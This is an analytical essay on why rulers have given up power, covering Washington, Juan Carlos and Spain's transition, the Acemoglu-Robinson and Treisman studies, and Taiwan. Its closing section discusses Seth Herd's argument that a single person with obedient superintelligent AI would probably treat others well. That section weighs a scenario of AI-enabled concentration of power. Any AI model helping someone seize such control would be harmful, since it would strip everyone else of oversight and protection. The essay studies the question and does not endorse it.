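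Sulla and Diocletian both gave up far more power than Washington ever held, and neither needed to be especially virtuous to do it. Sulla had published lists of his enemies for anyone to kill and had rewritten Rome's laws to suit his side. By the time he resigned, most of his opponents were dead and he had settled thousands of loyal veterans across Italy, so he was fairly safe. Diocletian had ruled for twenty years and had recently been very ill. When former colleagues urged him to return, he reportedly told them that they would not ask if they could see the cabbages he had grown. One hostile writer of the time claimed that his deputy Galerius had forced him out, so his abdication may not have been entirely voluntary.

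Washington's case can refute the claim that nobody gives up power unless forced, but it is hand-picked, since we remember him largely because he left. He had advantages besides his character. He owned a large estate, had no children of his own to succeed him, and did not have to fear prosecution in retirement.

The best evidence that Washington's character mattered is the conduct of other officers in his army. They faced the same weak Congress and had the same unpaid soldiers, and some of them were ready to threaten the government. Washington stopped them, but a more ambitious commander might well have led them.

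### The two-term precedent

Jefferson did more than Washington to make two terms a rule. In 1807 he declined to run again, citing Washington's example and warning that without some limit the presidency would in practice become an office for life. Later presidents usually followed the custom, though not always by choice. Ulysses Grant sought his party's nomination for a third term in 1880, but the delegates chose someone else. Theodore Roosevelt ran again in 1912, after nearly eight years as president, and lost.

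In 1940, with German armies in control of much of Europe, Franklin Roosevelt broke a two-term custom of more than 140 years by running for a third term and winning. He won a fourth in 1944 and died in office the next year. Congress then proposed the Twenty-second Amendment, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and the states ratified it in 1951. The amendment makes no exception for emergencies, although Washington had thought in 1788 that there should be one.

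## A chosen successor who changed the system: Juan Carlos and Spain

King Juan Carlos of Spain received his position from a dictator, unlike Washington, who had won his in a war. Francisco Franco, who had ruled since his side won the Spanish Civil War in 1939, spent two decades preparing Juan Carlos to carry on his regime. Juan Carlos became king on 22 November 1975, two days after Franco died. About three years later, Spain had a democratic constitution under which the king could do almost nothing alone.

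### The heir Franco trained

Spain had been without a king since Alfonso XIII went into exile in 1931, and Franco was in no hurry to bring one back. *El papel político del Rey Juan Carlos en la transición* (Bernecker, 1996) describes Franco as an anti-monarchist who wanted a more respectable form of government after Germany and Italy lost the Second World War. A 1947 law made Spain a kingdom, but it kept Franco as head of state and gave him the sole right to choose the future king. Alfonso's son, Don Juan, was the obvious candidate, but in 1945 he had publicly condemned the regime as a copy of the Axis dictatorships. In 1948, Franco and Don Juan agreed that Don Juan's young son, Juan Carlos, would go to school in Spain.

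Franco planned Juan Carlos's education, proposing in a 1954 letter two years at the army academy in Zaragoza, a year with the navy and air force, and two years of selected university courses. He also wanted Spaniards to get used to seeing the prince at his side. In July 1969 he finally named Juan Carlos as his successor, and the prince swore loyalty to Franco and to the principles of the National Movement, the only legal political organization. According to Bernecker, Franco chose him because he was a Bourbon, had always seemed loyal, was close to the army and had been preparing for twenty years. Franco told Don Juan that this was a new monarchy founded by the regime, not a return of the old one. The exiled writer Salvador de Madariaga thought that Don Juan might have been able to restore a liberal monarchy, but that Juan Carlos could not.

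Juan Carlos inherited wide powers, though the constitutional lawyer Torres del Moral somewhat exaggerates when he calls them almost unlimited in *De la monarquía vigilada a la monarquía parlamentaria*. The king commanded the armed forces and appointed the prime minister, but he had to choose the prime minister from three candidates put forward by the Council of the Realm, a very conservative body. Changing the regime's basic laws took a referendum and the votes of two-thirds of the Cortes, Franco's parliament. The new king was therefore strong within the existing system, but he needed the votes of Franco's own people to change it.

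### How Franco's parliament voted for its own end

Juan Carlos at first kept Franco's last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro, who proposed limited reforms, several of which met resistance. On 1 July 1976 the king asked him to resign. Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, who presided over both the Cortes and the Council of the Realm, then got Adolfo Suárez onto the list of three candidates for the king to choose from. Suárez received 12 of the 16 possible votes, fewer than either of the other two, but the king appointed him.

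Suárez had made his whole career in the Movement, and hardly anyone took him for a democrat. Share prices fell, and a historian who later became one of his ministers wrote an article titled "What an error, what an immense error!"

Sánchez-Cuenca (2012), in *El cambio político en la transición española*, points out that the king's decision was odd. Hardliners had just obstructed a mild reform, so the natural response would have been to replace Arias with someone more conservative. The king instead chose Suárez, who would take reform further. Because Suárez was the least likely candidate, everyone could see that he was the king's personal choice. Opposing him meant opposing the king, and Franco's testament had asked Spaniards to give Juan Carlos the same loyalty they had given Franco.

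The government's short Law for Political Reform replaced the Cortes with two chambers elected by universal suffrage, except that the king could appoint up to a fifth of the senators. The new chambers could change the constitution by an absolute majority. Legally, the law was the eighth of Franco's Fundamental Laws, so passing it did not break the old rules. In September Suárez explained it to the military chiefs, who generally accepted it. He was deliberately vague about whether the Communist Party would become legal.

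The Cortes had about 530 members, none of whom had won a free election. Franco had appointed some of them, and many others held seats through their posts in local government or the official union. *The Political Transition of the Francoist Cortes* (Sánchez Navarro, 1990) gives several reasons why the members voted to abolish their own parliament. They were not used to opposing a government, many were too young to have fought in the civil war, and some could hope for a career in democratic politics.

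Sánchez-Cuenca also offers an explanation for why the bolder reform did better than the milder one. In his account, most members, apart from a committed minority, mainly wanted to avoid being left out of whatever came next, so it was safer to vote with the side they expected to win. Arias had presented many separate measures, so members could support some and reject others, and nobody could tell how the whole reform would end. Suárez asked for one vote on one text, backed by the king and the military chiefs, so it was easy to predict that most members would vote yes. Sánchez-Cuenca's analysis of the voting records supports this explanation, but only indirectly.

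The government still had to bargain. Alianza Popular, a new conservative alliance with about 100 allies in the Cortes, wanted a majority voting system and threatened to abstain. The government kept proportional representation but agreed to guarantee each constituency a minimum number of seats, which gave more weight to rural Spain. On 18 November the law passed by 425 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions, according to Cortes Españolas (1976), the official record of the session. The law needed 332 votes, two-thirds of the 497 members present, and would have failed if 100 of its supporters had abstained.

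The vote was good for many members' careers. Sánchez Navarro counts about 80 of them among the 594 deputies and senators of the parliament elected in 1977. Of those who voted against the law, only one later won a seat. Military members were less supportive, and 13 of the 28 in the Cortes voted no, including seven lieutenant generals.

| Date | Who voted | On what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1969 | Cortes | Juan Carlos as Franco's successor | 491 for, 19 against, 9 abstentions |
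| November 1976 | Cortes | Law for Political Reform | 425 for, 59 against, 13 abstentions |
| December 1976 | Public | Law for Political Reform | 16.6 million for, 0.45 million against; turnout 77.7 percent |
| December 1978 | Public | Constitution | 88.5 percent for; turnout 67.1 percent |

The referendum of December 1976 is weak evidence of what Spaniards wanted, because the opposition parties were still illegal and nobody independent checked the campaign or the count. Torres del Moral says nobody can know whether there was fraud, and he thinks a court today would annul the result.

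### The Communists, the election and the constitution

The most dangerous step was legalizing the Communist Party, which many officers still regarded as their civil war enemy. Felipe González, the Socialist leader, had advised the Communists to wait until after the election. Suárez unexpectedly legalized them over the Easter weekend of 1977, which alarmed much of the army. In return, the Communists accepted the monarchy and its flag. Their leader, Santiago Carrillo, later told Torres del Moral that after talking to the king and Suárez, he realized the change was serious and his party must not be left out.

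Suárez's new party, the Union of the Democratic Centre, came first in the election of 15 June 1977 but did not win a majority. Left and right had almost equal support overall, which the people in power had not expected. Sánchez-Cuenca finds hardly any bargaining between the regime and the opposition before this election, although Spaniards often remember the transition as a grand bargain between them. Until then, the regime had written the rules by itself. After the near-tie, each side needed the other to write a constitution, which voters approved in December 1978.

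The new constitution took away nearly all the king's power, since a minister or another elected politician must now sign almost all his official acts. But he kept the throne for himself and his heirs, and when he abdicated in 2014, it passed to his son Felipe. La Moncloa's *Part II The Crown*, the government's English text of the relevant articles, also states that the king is "inviolable" and "shall not be held accountable". He kept some influence over foreign policy too, because the constitution was vague about his part in it.

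The king gave up power in stages. The 1976 reform still let him appoint senators and put questions to a referendum, and an elected parliament then drafted the articles that removed most of his remaining powers. We do not know how much he had meant to keep. He may have conceded more than he intended, which is the danger Meng and colleagues describe, but there is no sign that he resisted.

### The night of 23 February 1981

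The constitution had not changed whom the officers obeyed. On 23 February 1981 Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 armed Civil Guards stormed parliament during a vote on a new prime minister and held the deputies hostage for 18 hours. General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets of Valencia, and General Alfonso Armada, who had once worked in the royal household, offered to lead a coalition government. All three claimed to act in the king's name. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 24 February, Juan Carlos appeared on television to denounce the coup, and it collapsed later that day.

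People have argued ever since about whether the king knew of the plot or hesitated before opposing it. In February 2026 the Spanish government declassified 153 documents on the coup. Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) reports that nothing in them shows he approved the coup. One document of uncertain authorship, apparently written by plotters, lists leaving the king free as their first mistake. Some plotters had wanted to kill him if he refused to join them.

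The files also record some of what Juan Carlos said that night. Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup* (2026) describes a call in which he warned Milans del Bosch that any coup would be a coup against the king. At 4 a.m. he told Milans, "This must end once and for all."

The documents contain much less about the months before the coup, and almost nothing about how the conspirators organized it. In phone calls that the Civil Guard intercepted, Tejero's wife and daughter said he had told them that the king was behind the plot. This is only second-hand evidence, and Tejero needed to believe it or needed others to. An intelligence note of February 1982, which is more awkward for the king, reports suspicions that he had met secretly with some of the main plotters before their trial to keep the proceedings from damaging the crown. Such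 meetings would show that he wanted to protect himself after the coup, but not that he had supported it.

It is also unclear how complete the release is. The government said it covered all the information found so far, but *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026) also reports a government estimate that the release amounts to about a quarter of the documents located. The full record of the Supreme Court trial is still secret.

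The king gave his own version in his 2025 memoir, *Reconciliation*. He writes that he telephoned all eleven captains general, the regional army commanders, and that about half of them favoured the coup but would not act against him. The files contain no transcripts of these calls, so nobody can check the claim. The memoir is also a problematic source because Juan Carlos says openly that he wants to reclaim his story, after scandals over his affairs and money drove him into exile. Charles Powell, a historian who once wrote a book calling the king the pilot of the change, told the Associated Press (2025) that the memoir's French co-author was not particularly well informed about Spain, and that this undermined the book's credibility.

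One commander's account supports the king's claim about the army's loyalty. The captain general of Madrid, who kept his troops out of the coup, said the king had ordered him to stop it. "If he had ordered me to assault the Cortes, I would have done so," he added, as quoted by The Conversation. Juan Carlos had given up his legal powers by 1981, but he still had much of the personal authority over the army that Franco had left him. He used it to defend the constitution, though Spanish democracy was hardly secure while it depended so much on one man's orders to his generals.

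### Conviction or survival

Juan Carlos presents himself as a convinced democrat, writing in his memoir, "I gave freedom to the Spanish people by establishing democracy". He also says he respected Franco enormously (Macdonald and Laing, 2025, *Spain's exiled former king feels abandoned by son, according to memoir*).

Juan Carlos repeatedly praised Franco in public before 1975. This is weak evidence of his beliefs, because Franco could still have replaced him as heir. Juan Carlos's cousin Alfonso de Borbón had married Franco's granddaughter, and Franco had remarked that Alfonso was a second possibility. Juan Carlos would have had to give the same speeches even if he wanted democracy.

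Juan Carlos gave a few early signs of conviction. While Franco lay dying, he overruled the interior minister and had a passport issued to González, whose party was still illegal. Elcano Royal Institute's *King Juan Carlos, Spain's extraordinary ambassador* treats this as a signal of his intentions. In his first speech as king, he promised to be the king of all Spaniards and called for everyone to take part in decisions. But less than a month later, he did not mention democracy when he addressed Arias's new government.

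The appointment of Suárez is stronger evidence. Sánchez-Cuenca disagrees with the many historians who assume that Arias's reform was bound to fail. He thinks the government might have agreed with the Cortes on a system that left the opposition a marginal role, and he cannot tell whether protesters would have been strong enough to wreck it. If he is right, the king gave up a real chance to keep more of his power by appointing Suárez.

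He also had good selfish reasons to do so. In 1967 his wife's brother, King Constantine of Greece, had sworn in a military government, then tried to overthrow it and fled abroad. After the dictatorship fell in 1974, Greeks voted to abolish the monarchy. A revolution ended Portugal's dictatorship the same year. The Conversation's article notes that when Franco died, Spain became the only monarchy in southern Europe apart from Monaco, and argues that a constitutional monarchy was the only kind a king could still hope to keep. Democracy was also a condition for joining the European Economic Community, which much of Spanish business wanted.

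Meanwhile, Spaniards were putting pressure on the regime. In the winter of 1975–76, large strikes broke out in Madrid, Vitoria and the industrial towns around Barcelona, and crowds marched for the release of political prisoners. The Conversation's article credits this pressure from below with bringing about democracy, and says the king's skill lay in securing his own place in it. *Spain's parliamentary monarchy has served the country well*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, gives him more credit, arguing that only reform from within could have worked because Franco's supporters still held every important institution. The article defends the monarchy, but it is right about who held the institutions.

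Sánchez-Cuenca's evidence supports a view between these positions. He and Paloma Aguilar collected monthly figures on strikes and details of almost 2,000 demonstrations. He concludes that the protests split Franco's politicians and made some reform unavoidable, but were too weak to bring the regime down, partly because most Spaniards were cautious. By mid-March 1976 the government thought it could keep control of the streets. The king replaced Arias more than three months later, so he probably did not act in a panic. The protests can explain why the regime had to change something, but not why the king chose the more ambitious reform.

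Juan Carlos's conviction and self-interest are hard to separate, because either would have led him to do nearly the same things. Even opposing the 1981 coup fit both motives, since a king who owed his throne to the generals might have lost it, as Constantine of Greece did. Self-interest is enough to explain most of what Juan Carlos did. He gave up powers he might well have lost anyway and kept the crown, which is close to the kind of investment Ikenberry describes. The strongest evidence that he also acted from conviction is that he chose Suárez when a safer-looking compromise was still available.

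### Franco's mistake

A third explanation is that Spain became a democracy because Franco misjudged his heir. Franco meant the monarchy to preserve his regime, and he had told the Cortes that Juan Carlos would help to leave everything "tied up and well tied up" for the future. In his dataset of democratic transitions, the political scientist Daniel Treisman classifies Spain as a mistake by the old regime.

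Franco could observe Juan Carlos only while he was alive to punish him, but his plan depended on how the prince would behave after his death. More careful training could not have fixed this weakness. Franco also gave his heir everything needed to dismantle the regime: command of the army, the right to appoint a prime minister and the loyalty of Franco's own supporters. Luck also played a part. Franco made his closest collaborator, Admiral Luis Carrero Blanco, prime minister in June 1973, but the Basque separatist group ETA assassinated him that December. Carrero Blanco had backed Juan Carlos as heir, but he might have been much harder to remove than Arias.

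The mistake explains how Juan Carlos got the chance to change the system, but not why he took it. Kim Jong Il in North Korea and Bashar al-Assad in Syria had the same chance when they inherited dictatorships from their fathers, but they kept the dictatorships. Unlike them, Juan Carlos had a crown he could keep under a democracy, and he had just seen how a king in Greece lost his.

Spain is therefore poor evidence that a man who has built up great power will share it, because Franco never did. When he was seriously ill in July 1974, he let Juan Carlos take over as acting head of state, but he took his powers back in September, as soon as he had recovered. The next autumn Juan Carlos refused to stand in again until the doctors said Franco would not recover. Juan Carlos, who did give the power up, had not fought for it and was only 37 when he received it. He had it to give up only because Franco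 was mortal and had to leave it to somebody whose aims he could not control.

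## How often rulers have given up power by choice

The cases so far all involve somebody who gave something up or offered to, so they cannot show how common this is. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined every transition to democracy he could identify since 1800 and asked whether the ruler had chosen it. Between 22 and 39 percent of the cases fit at least one of the main theories of deliberate democratization, depending on how he defined democracy. Rulers' mistakes contributed to between 67 and 85 percent of them.

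### Why a promise of money may not be enough

Britain's ruling class extended the vote to more men in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927, and the tax system became much more progressive. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that despite the prospect of higher taxes, the elite extended the vote to prevent a revolution, because the poor would not have believed a mere promise to share the wealth.

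In their model, the elite would rather calm an occasional threat of revolt with payments, which it can stop once the danger has passed. The poor know the payments can stop, so the elite has a commitment problem. How serious the problem is depends on how often the threat returns.

An example with invented numbers shows when payments fail. Suppose a poor person gets 10 units in an ordinary year and 15 in a year when the elite pays as much as it can. In a democracy he would get 15 every year. A revolution would destroy part of the economy and leave him with 13 a year from then on. People value each year 10 percent less than the one before, so the current year gets a tenth of the total weight they give to this year and all later ones.

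If the threat returns in one year out of ten, payments only in dangerous years would give him 15 now and an average of 10.5 a year afterwards. Weighted by how much he cares about each year, this is worth about 11 a year, so he would do better to revolt. The elite would promise him 15 every year, but only giving him the vote makes that promise believable, because otherwise the elite would have no reason to keep paying once the danger was over.

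If the threat returns in eight years out of ten, the elite will have to keep paying most of the time. The payments are then worth about 14 a year, more than a revolution would bring, so the elite can keep its power.

| How often the threat returns | Yearly value of payments to a poor person | Yearly value of a revolution | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year in 10 | 11 | 13 | Extends the vote |
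| 8 years in 10 | 14 | 13 | Pays in dangerous years and keeps power |
| Never | No payments; he gets 10 | No chance to revolt | Gives nothing |

So the elite shares power when the threat is serious but rare. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state instead of extending the vote. The example is imperfect because German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, although that parliament could not choose the government.

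Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that the elite can never take the vote back. They admit that coups happen, but argue that excluding people again is difficult once they have formed parties. They also expect democracy to bring redistribution, but the evidence is mixed. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later found in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* that inequality does not fall uniformly after countries democratize.

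The commitment problem can also stop a ruler from leaving. If reformers offer to compensate him for going peacefully, he has little reason to believe them, because they will have no incentive to pay once he is out of power. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explains this in its background paper on the economics prize it gave to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson.

### Treisman's count

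In other theories, rulers democratize for different reasons. They may need citizens to fight in a war, or want new voters who will support them against a rival party. Reformers within the elite may hope that politicians who face a larger electorate will spend money on public services instead of favours for their friends. Two groups that have fought without either winning may agree to settle their disputes through elections.

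To see how often these theories hold, Treisman began with 316 episodes that counted as democratization under at least one of eight definitions. Two of the definitions required a country's score on a numerical scale of democracy to rise by a large amount within three years. Three required a country to cross a line, for instance by holding free elections in which at least half of the men could vote. The other three required both. He then dropped 46 episodes in which he found no democratic reform. Chile, for example, had qualified in 1909 only because rising literacy pushed the share of men who could vote above half. Each definition covered between 51 and 183 of the remaining 270 episodes.

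Treisman summarized what happened in each episode and how historians interpreted it, filling more than 2,300 pages and drawing on over 2,000 sources. He then checked whether the events fit each theory. To fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, for instance, people had to protest over economic demands, the rulers had to give the protesters political rights in response, and the reform had to commit the elite to redistribution and calm the protests. He rated each judgement on a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes" and counted a theory as fitting only if he chose one of the top two ratings.

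| Why rulers might choose democracy | An example | Average share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| To make a promise of redistribution believable | South Africa, 1994 | 5 percent |
| To win votes against rivals | Britain, 1884 | 5 percent |
| To motivate people to fight for the regime | Italy, 1912 | 5 percent |
| To reduce patronage | Ottoman Empire, 1876 | 2 percent |
| To end a long deadlock between groups | Venezuela, 1958 | 16 percent |
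| At least one of these | | 29 percent |

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory did poorly even though popular unrest came before at least three-quarters of the transitions. Treisman explains in an essay for the magazine Asterisk that in almost half of the cases with unrest, the protesters overthrew the ruler and somebody else introduced democracy. In more than a fifth, people were protesting about something other than redistribution, such as a lost war or a rigged election. Treisman also cites Adam Przeworski's study of 348 extensions of the vote, which found that they were more common after unrest, and David Art's study of 16 Western democratizations, which found strong evidence of fear of revolution in only two.

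These theories show that rulers sometimes democratize deliberately, but not necessarily voluntarily. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the elite would lose everything if it refused to democratize, and a government that needs soldiers may lose the war if it refuses. The best-fitting theory is about deadlock, in which neither side can defeat the other, so it does not describe a dominant actor. Only the theories about winning votes and reducing patronage clearly allow for a ruler who could have kept his power, and they fit about 5 and 2 percent of the cases, respectively.

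None of the five theories covers a ruler who shares power because he thinks it is right. Acemoglu and Robinson considered whether the elite's values had changed but thought the threat of revolution mattered more in the main European cases.

### What counts as a mistake

Treisman defines a mistake as a choice that, given the true probabilities, had a lower expected payoff for the ruler than another available choice. If one plan gives a regime a 20 percent chance of survival and another gives it 10 percent, a ruler who wants it to survive makes a mistake by choosing the second, even if he could not have known the odds. A ruler who takes a sensible gamble and loses has not made a mistake, and neither has one who gives up power to avoid bloodshed, if he cares more about avoiding it than about staying in office.

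As protests spread through Paris in 1848, King Louis-Philippe's new prime minister begged him to raise the share of the population that could vote from about 0.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The king's refusal was an especially clear mistake, and he lost his throne. In Treisman's cases, the most common mistakes were alienating the army, using violence that provoked more opposition, and mishandling an election or referendum.

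To check his judgements, Treisman gave a research assistant the sources for 14 randomly chosen episodes, but not his original results. Both attributed 12 of the 14 to mistakes. They disagreed about one of the other two, which Treisman thought unavoidable and the assistant thought deliberate. This is reassuring, but the check was small and the assistant used sources Treisman had selected. A coder who blamed a mistake every time would also have agreed with him on 12 of the 14.

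Mistakes are easy to spot in hindsight, and some of Treisman's colleagues objected that a researcher can call any puzzling decision irrational. He replies that the researcher must first work out what the best choice would have been, then find evidence of what the ruler was thinking. He also found at least two mistakes in half of the cases, so a critic would have to reject many of his judgements to overturn the main result.

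A more serious problem is that Treisman did not look for mistakes by rulers who stayed in power. A historian could probably find a few important mistakes in almost any long reign. If rulers who stayed in power made them just as often, mistakes would explain much less than the count suggests. Treisman acknowledges that he studied only cases in which democratization occurred, and he makes no general causal claim.

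### When choice follows a mistake

The shares for deliberate choice and for mistakes can add up to more than 100 percent because a case can involve both. On average across the eight definitions, one of the five theories fit in 29 percent of cases, a mistake contributed in 74 percent, and both were true in 19 percent. The other figures below follow from these by subtraction.

| | A mistake contributed | No clear mistake | Total |
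|---|---|---|---|
| At least one theory fits | 19 percent | 10 percent | 29 percent |
| None of the five fits | 55 percent | 16 percent | 71 percent |
| Total | 74 percent | 26 percent | 100 percent |

In 1988, General Augusto Pinochet of Chile held a referendum he was sure he would win. After he lost, he spent his remaining time in office negotiating protections for the armed forces. He negotiated deliberately, but he needed to only because he had misjudged the voters. Treisman compares rulers in this position to a chess player who resigns once checkmate is unavoidable.

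He labels a case "democratization by mistake" if any important error helped bring it about, even if a later decision was free. Cases with this label can therefore include rulers who gave up power willingly. Spain is in this group, although Juan Carlos chose reform himself.

Treisman's rule for deliberate cases can also mislead, but in the opposite direction, because it can count a government as choosing freely when a foreign army ordered it to hold elections. He classifies a transition as deliberate if he finds no clear mistake and the ruler was still in office when the reforms were announced. On average, 23 percent of cases meet this test. In about two-thirds of those, none of the five theories applied, and the rulers acted for other reasons, including foreign occupation and international pressure.

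Between 6 and 15 percent of transitions fit one of the theories and involved no mistake. This share is a better measure of how often rulers calculated that democracy would serve them, though some of those rulers were facing a revolution or a war.

### Taiwan and the parties that expected to win

The political scientists Slater and Wong think researchers have overlooked a kind of ruler who democratizes from strength, which they call "conceding to thrive." When a military government gives way to democracy, the generals leave office, but a ruling party can hold free elections and win them. The party gives up the certainty of winning, but it may govern for longer than it would have as a dictatorship.

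Slater and Wong argue that a ruling party is likely to concede democracy only under three conditions. The party needs to be strong enough to expect a comfortable victory, usually because it has built an effective state and overseen rapid growth. It also needs a clear warning that it has begun to decline, such as a bad election result, an economic crisis, mass protests or pressure from a foreign patron. Finally, its leaders have to decide that reform is the best way to stop the decline. A party at its peak sees no need to take the risk, so the opportunity comes after the peak but while the party can still expect to win, a period Slater and Wong call the "bittersweet spot". Like Ikenberry's victorious state, the party gives something up because it expects its lead to shrink.

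Their main example is the Kuomintang in Taiwan, the same party that took land from the island's landlords in the 1950s. By the early 1980s Taiwan had become much richer, but the party was losing some support among voters, even in elections it had rigged in its favour. The United States, its protector, had also switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979. In September 1986 opposition politicians illegally founded the Democratic Progressive Party. President Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, did not suppress it, and in July 1987 he ended martial law.

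Chiang died six months later, and his successor, Lee Teng-hui, went much further. Members elected on the mainland in the 1940s held many of the legislature's seats until 1991, and in 1992 voters elected the whole legislature for the first time. The Kuomintang won that election and the first direct presidential election, in 1996. It lost the presidency in 2000, when a split in the party helped the opposition win with 39 percent of the vote, but regained it in 2008.

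This was a fairly voluntary act by a dominant party. The Kuomintang still controlled the army and police in 1986 and could have arrested the opposition's leaders, as it had after a protest in 1979. But it gave up less than it seems, since it stayed in power for 13 years after martial law ended.

Treisman agrees that a ruler who democratizes because he expects to dominate free elections has not made a mistake. Under the coding rules in the online appendix to *Democracy by mistake* (2020), such a case can count as deliberate choice. A ruling party that expects to lose votes and thinks reform will slow the loss fits the theory that rulers democratize to win votes against rivals. That theory fit only about 5 percent of cases, so conceding to thrive has probably been rare outside Asia.

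But Treisman also names Taiwan as a country where a ruling party chose a leader who then undermined its regime. Party veterans were so angry with Lee that they expelled him after he left office. Both accounts may be partly true, because Chiang could have made a shrewd concession while the veterans misjudged Lee, who carried it out.

A ruling party's concessions look shrewd in hindsight if it wins the election that follows and foolish if it loses. Poland's Communists expected to do well when they allowed a partly free election in 1989, but they lost badly, and Treisman counts their decision as a mistake. In principle he judges a decision by the odds at the time, but the result is often the best evidence of those odds, so a researcher may call the same gamble a choice in one country and a mistake in another.

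Critics of Slater and Wong doubt that the rulers had as much freedom as the theory implies. Gammon (2023), in *Dictating democratisation*, a review of their later book, points out that even in Taiwan and South Korea, people kept protesting, and a crackdown might have caused greater unrest. He writes that observers can look at the same facts and disagree about whether a regime gave up power by choice or was forced to. Slater and Wong answer that these governments had crushed protests before and had strong enough states to do it again. This shows that repression was possible, but not how much it would have harmed the governments in the 1980s.

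Gammon also notes that rulers can take such concessions back. The conservatives who allowed competitive elections in Thailand and Myanmar accepted democracy only as long as it served them. They found that they could not win, and the democratic experiments collapsed. Myanmar's army seized power again in 2021.

It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. In an otherwise admiring review of Slater and Wong's *From Development to Democracy*, Hanelt (2023) finds it unclear how they decided which countries to include. Slater and Wong classify strong regimes that have not democratized either as "candidates" that may still do so or as "embittered" ones that missed their chance. Singapore is a candidate. In 2012, after a mild setback at the polls for the ruling People's Action Party, Slater and Wong thought the party was in the ideal position to concede and thrive. It has not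 conceded, and in May 2025 it raised its share of the vote to about 66 percent. They can reply that the party never received a strong enough warning, but then the theory explains Singapore's choice only after the fact.

### From transitions to rulers

Treisman started with transitions to democracy and looked back at what caused them. His figures can therefore be used to estimate how many of those transitions rulers chose. The most important question is what share of all rulers made that choice, and even a perfect classification of his cases would not answer it. If only two autocrats in history had ever allowed democracy and both had done so freely, the share of chosen transitions would be 100 percent, though almost no ruler had chosen to democratize.

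To estimate the chance that a ruler will democratize, we also need to count the years in which autocracies stayed as they were. In 1900 the world had roughly 50 independent countries, of which Treisman counts only five as electoral democracies. Today it has nearly 200, and 90 were electoral democracies in 2022. The number of autocracies has therefore risen from about 45 to about 100. If the average between 1800 and 2015 was 50, which is a rough guess, there were about 11,000 country-years of autocracy in that period.

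| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizations since 1800 | 51 | 183 |
| Share that Treisman classifies as deliberate | 14 percent | 31 percent |
| Deliberate democratizations | 7 | 57 |
| Chance in a given year of autocracy | About 1 in 1,600 | About 1 in 190 |
| Chance over 20 years | About 1 percent | About 10 percent |

The estimate is crude. If the average number of autocracies was 100, every chance in the table would be about half as large. The yearly chance has also varied widely, since many of the transitions came in the few decades after 1974. But even by the high estimate, an autocracy has usually had at most about a one in ten chance of deliberately democratizing within twenty years.

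This estimate covers both secure and insecure rulers, and the chance for a secure ruler could be higher or lower. Treisman's deliberate cases include governments that were under foreign pressure or afraid of revolt, and leaving them out would lower the estimate. But most autocrats were not secure either, and leaving out the insecure ones would raise it by reducing the number of years we divide by. If rulers were secure in a quarter of those 11,000 years, and ten of the deliberate democratizations took place under them, the yearly chance for a secure ruler would be about 1 in 275. If only one did, it would be 1 in 2,750. Treisman did not record how secure each ruler was, so we cannot tell which figure is closer.

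The count also leaves out people who gave up power without creating a democracy, such as Diocletian and Washington. It excludes dictators who accepted some limits on their power but remained dictators, and states that restrained themselves abroad, as the United States did after 1945. Rulers have therefore shared some power more often than these figures suggest, though many kept most of it.

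## The case that a secure holder of AI power would share

Most autocrats have had enemies who might kill them if they lost power, which may be one reason so few gave it up. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Seth Herd argues that this makes them a poor guide to how a ruler with obedient superintelligent AI would behave. Such a ruler would be safe, well informed and richer than anyone in history, and Herd expects most people in that position to treat everyone else well. The essay grew out of a debate with a writer called cousin_it, who expects the opposite. The two privately exchanged drafts for about a month, revising them to answer each other, and still disagreed.

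### Threat, ignorance and scarcity

Herd blames most of the cruelty of past rulers on their circumstances. A monarch who lost his throne risked torture and death for himself and his family. Rulers were also badly informed, because their subordinates told them what they wanted to hear. A Soviet regional party chief assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Other rulers wanted resources they could get only by hurting people, as Leopold II of Belgium did when he brutalized the Congo for its rubber.

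None of this would apply to a ruler whose AI could defeat any rebellion, give him accurate information and produce more than he could use. He would need only a little goodwill to make people's lives better, since he could simply tell the AI to do it. Herd thinks that nearly everyone wishes others more good than harm.

He also claims, more boldly, that "secure power probably purifies". He thinks circumstances shape people's character much more than we usually suppose, so a ruler with centuries to reflect, an honest AI adviser and critics he had no reason to fear would probably become kinder. Herd expects most such rulers to end up wanting other people to be happy and free, though they would keep a lot of resources for their own projects.

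Herd estimates that if one person gained lasting control of superintelligent AI, the chance of a good or very good outcome would be 90 to 99 percent. He puts the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 percent, mainly because the ruler might be a sadist or lack empathy. These ranges leave almost no probability for outcomes in between, partly because his idea of a good outcome is broad. A future locked into one ruler's traditional values would count as good if everyone in it were happy.

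Herd repeatedly says that he is very unsure and that the matter is far too uncertain to bet the future on. He says he has spent limited time on the subject and found almost no other close analysis of it. He would prefer to slow or pause AI development. He defends concentrated power mainly as less dangerous than giving many people AI that can invent new weapons, since one of them might use it to cause a catastrophe.

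The historical part of Herd's argument is thin. One of his main examples is Russian serfdom, where he thinks nobles exploited their serfs for money and seldom out of sadism, but he admits that everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models. A commenter objected that a selfish motive is no excuse, because decent people do not hurt others for profit, and someone who ruins a family for a small gain must care very little about them. Herd replied that caring a little is enough if the ruler cannot profit from hurting anyone.

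### What generosity would cost

Whether a little goodwill is enough depends on how much the ruler would lose by being generous. Suppose he keeps a share x of all resources, and his satisfaction is x/(x + 0.0001). He would be half satisfied with one ten-thousandth of everything, which in today's world economy would be more than $10 billion a year. His satisfaction would be 0.9999 if he kept everything and 0.9990 if he kept only a tenth, so giving away nine-tenths would lower it by less than 0.1 percent.

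If his satisfaction rose in proportion to his resources, the same gift would cost him 90 percent of it.

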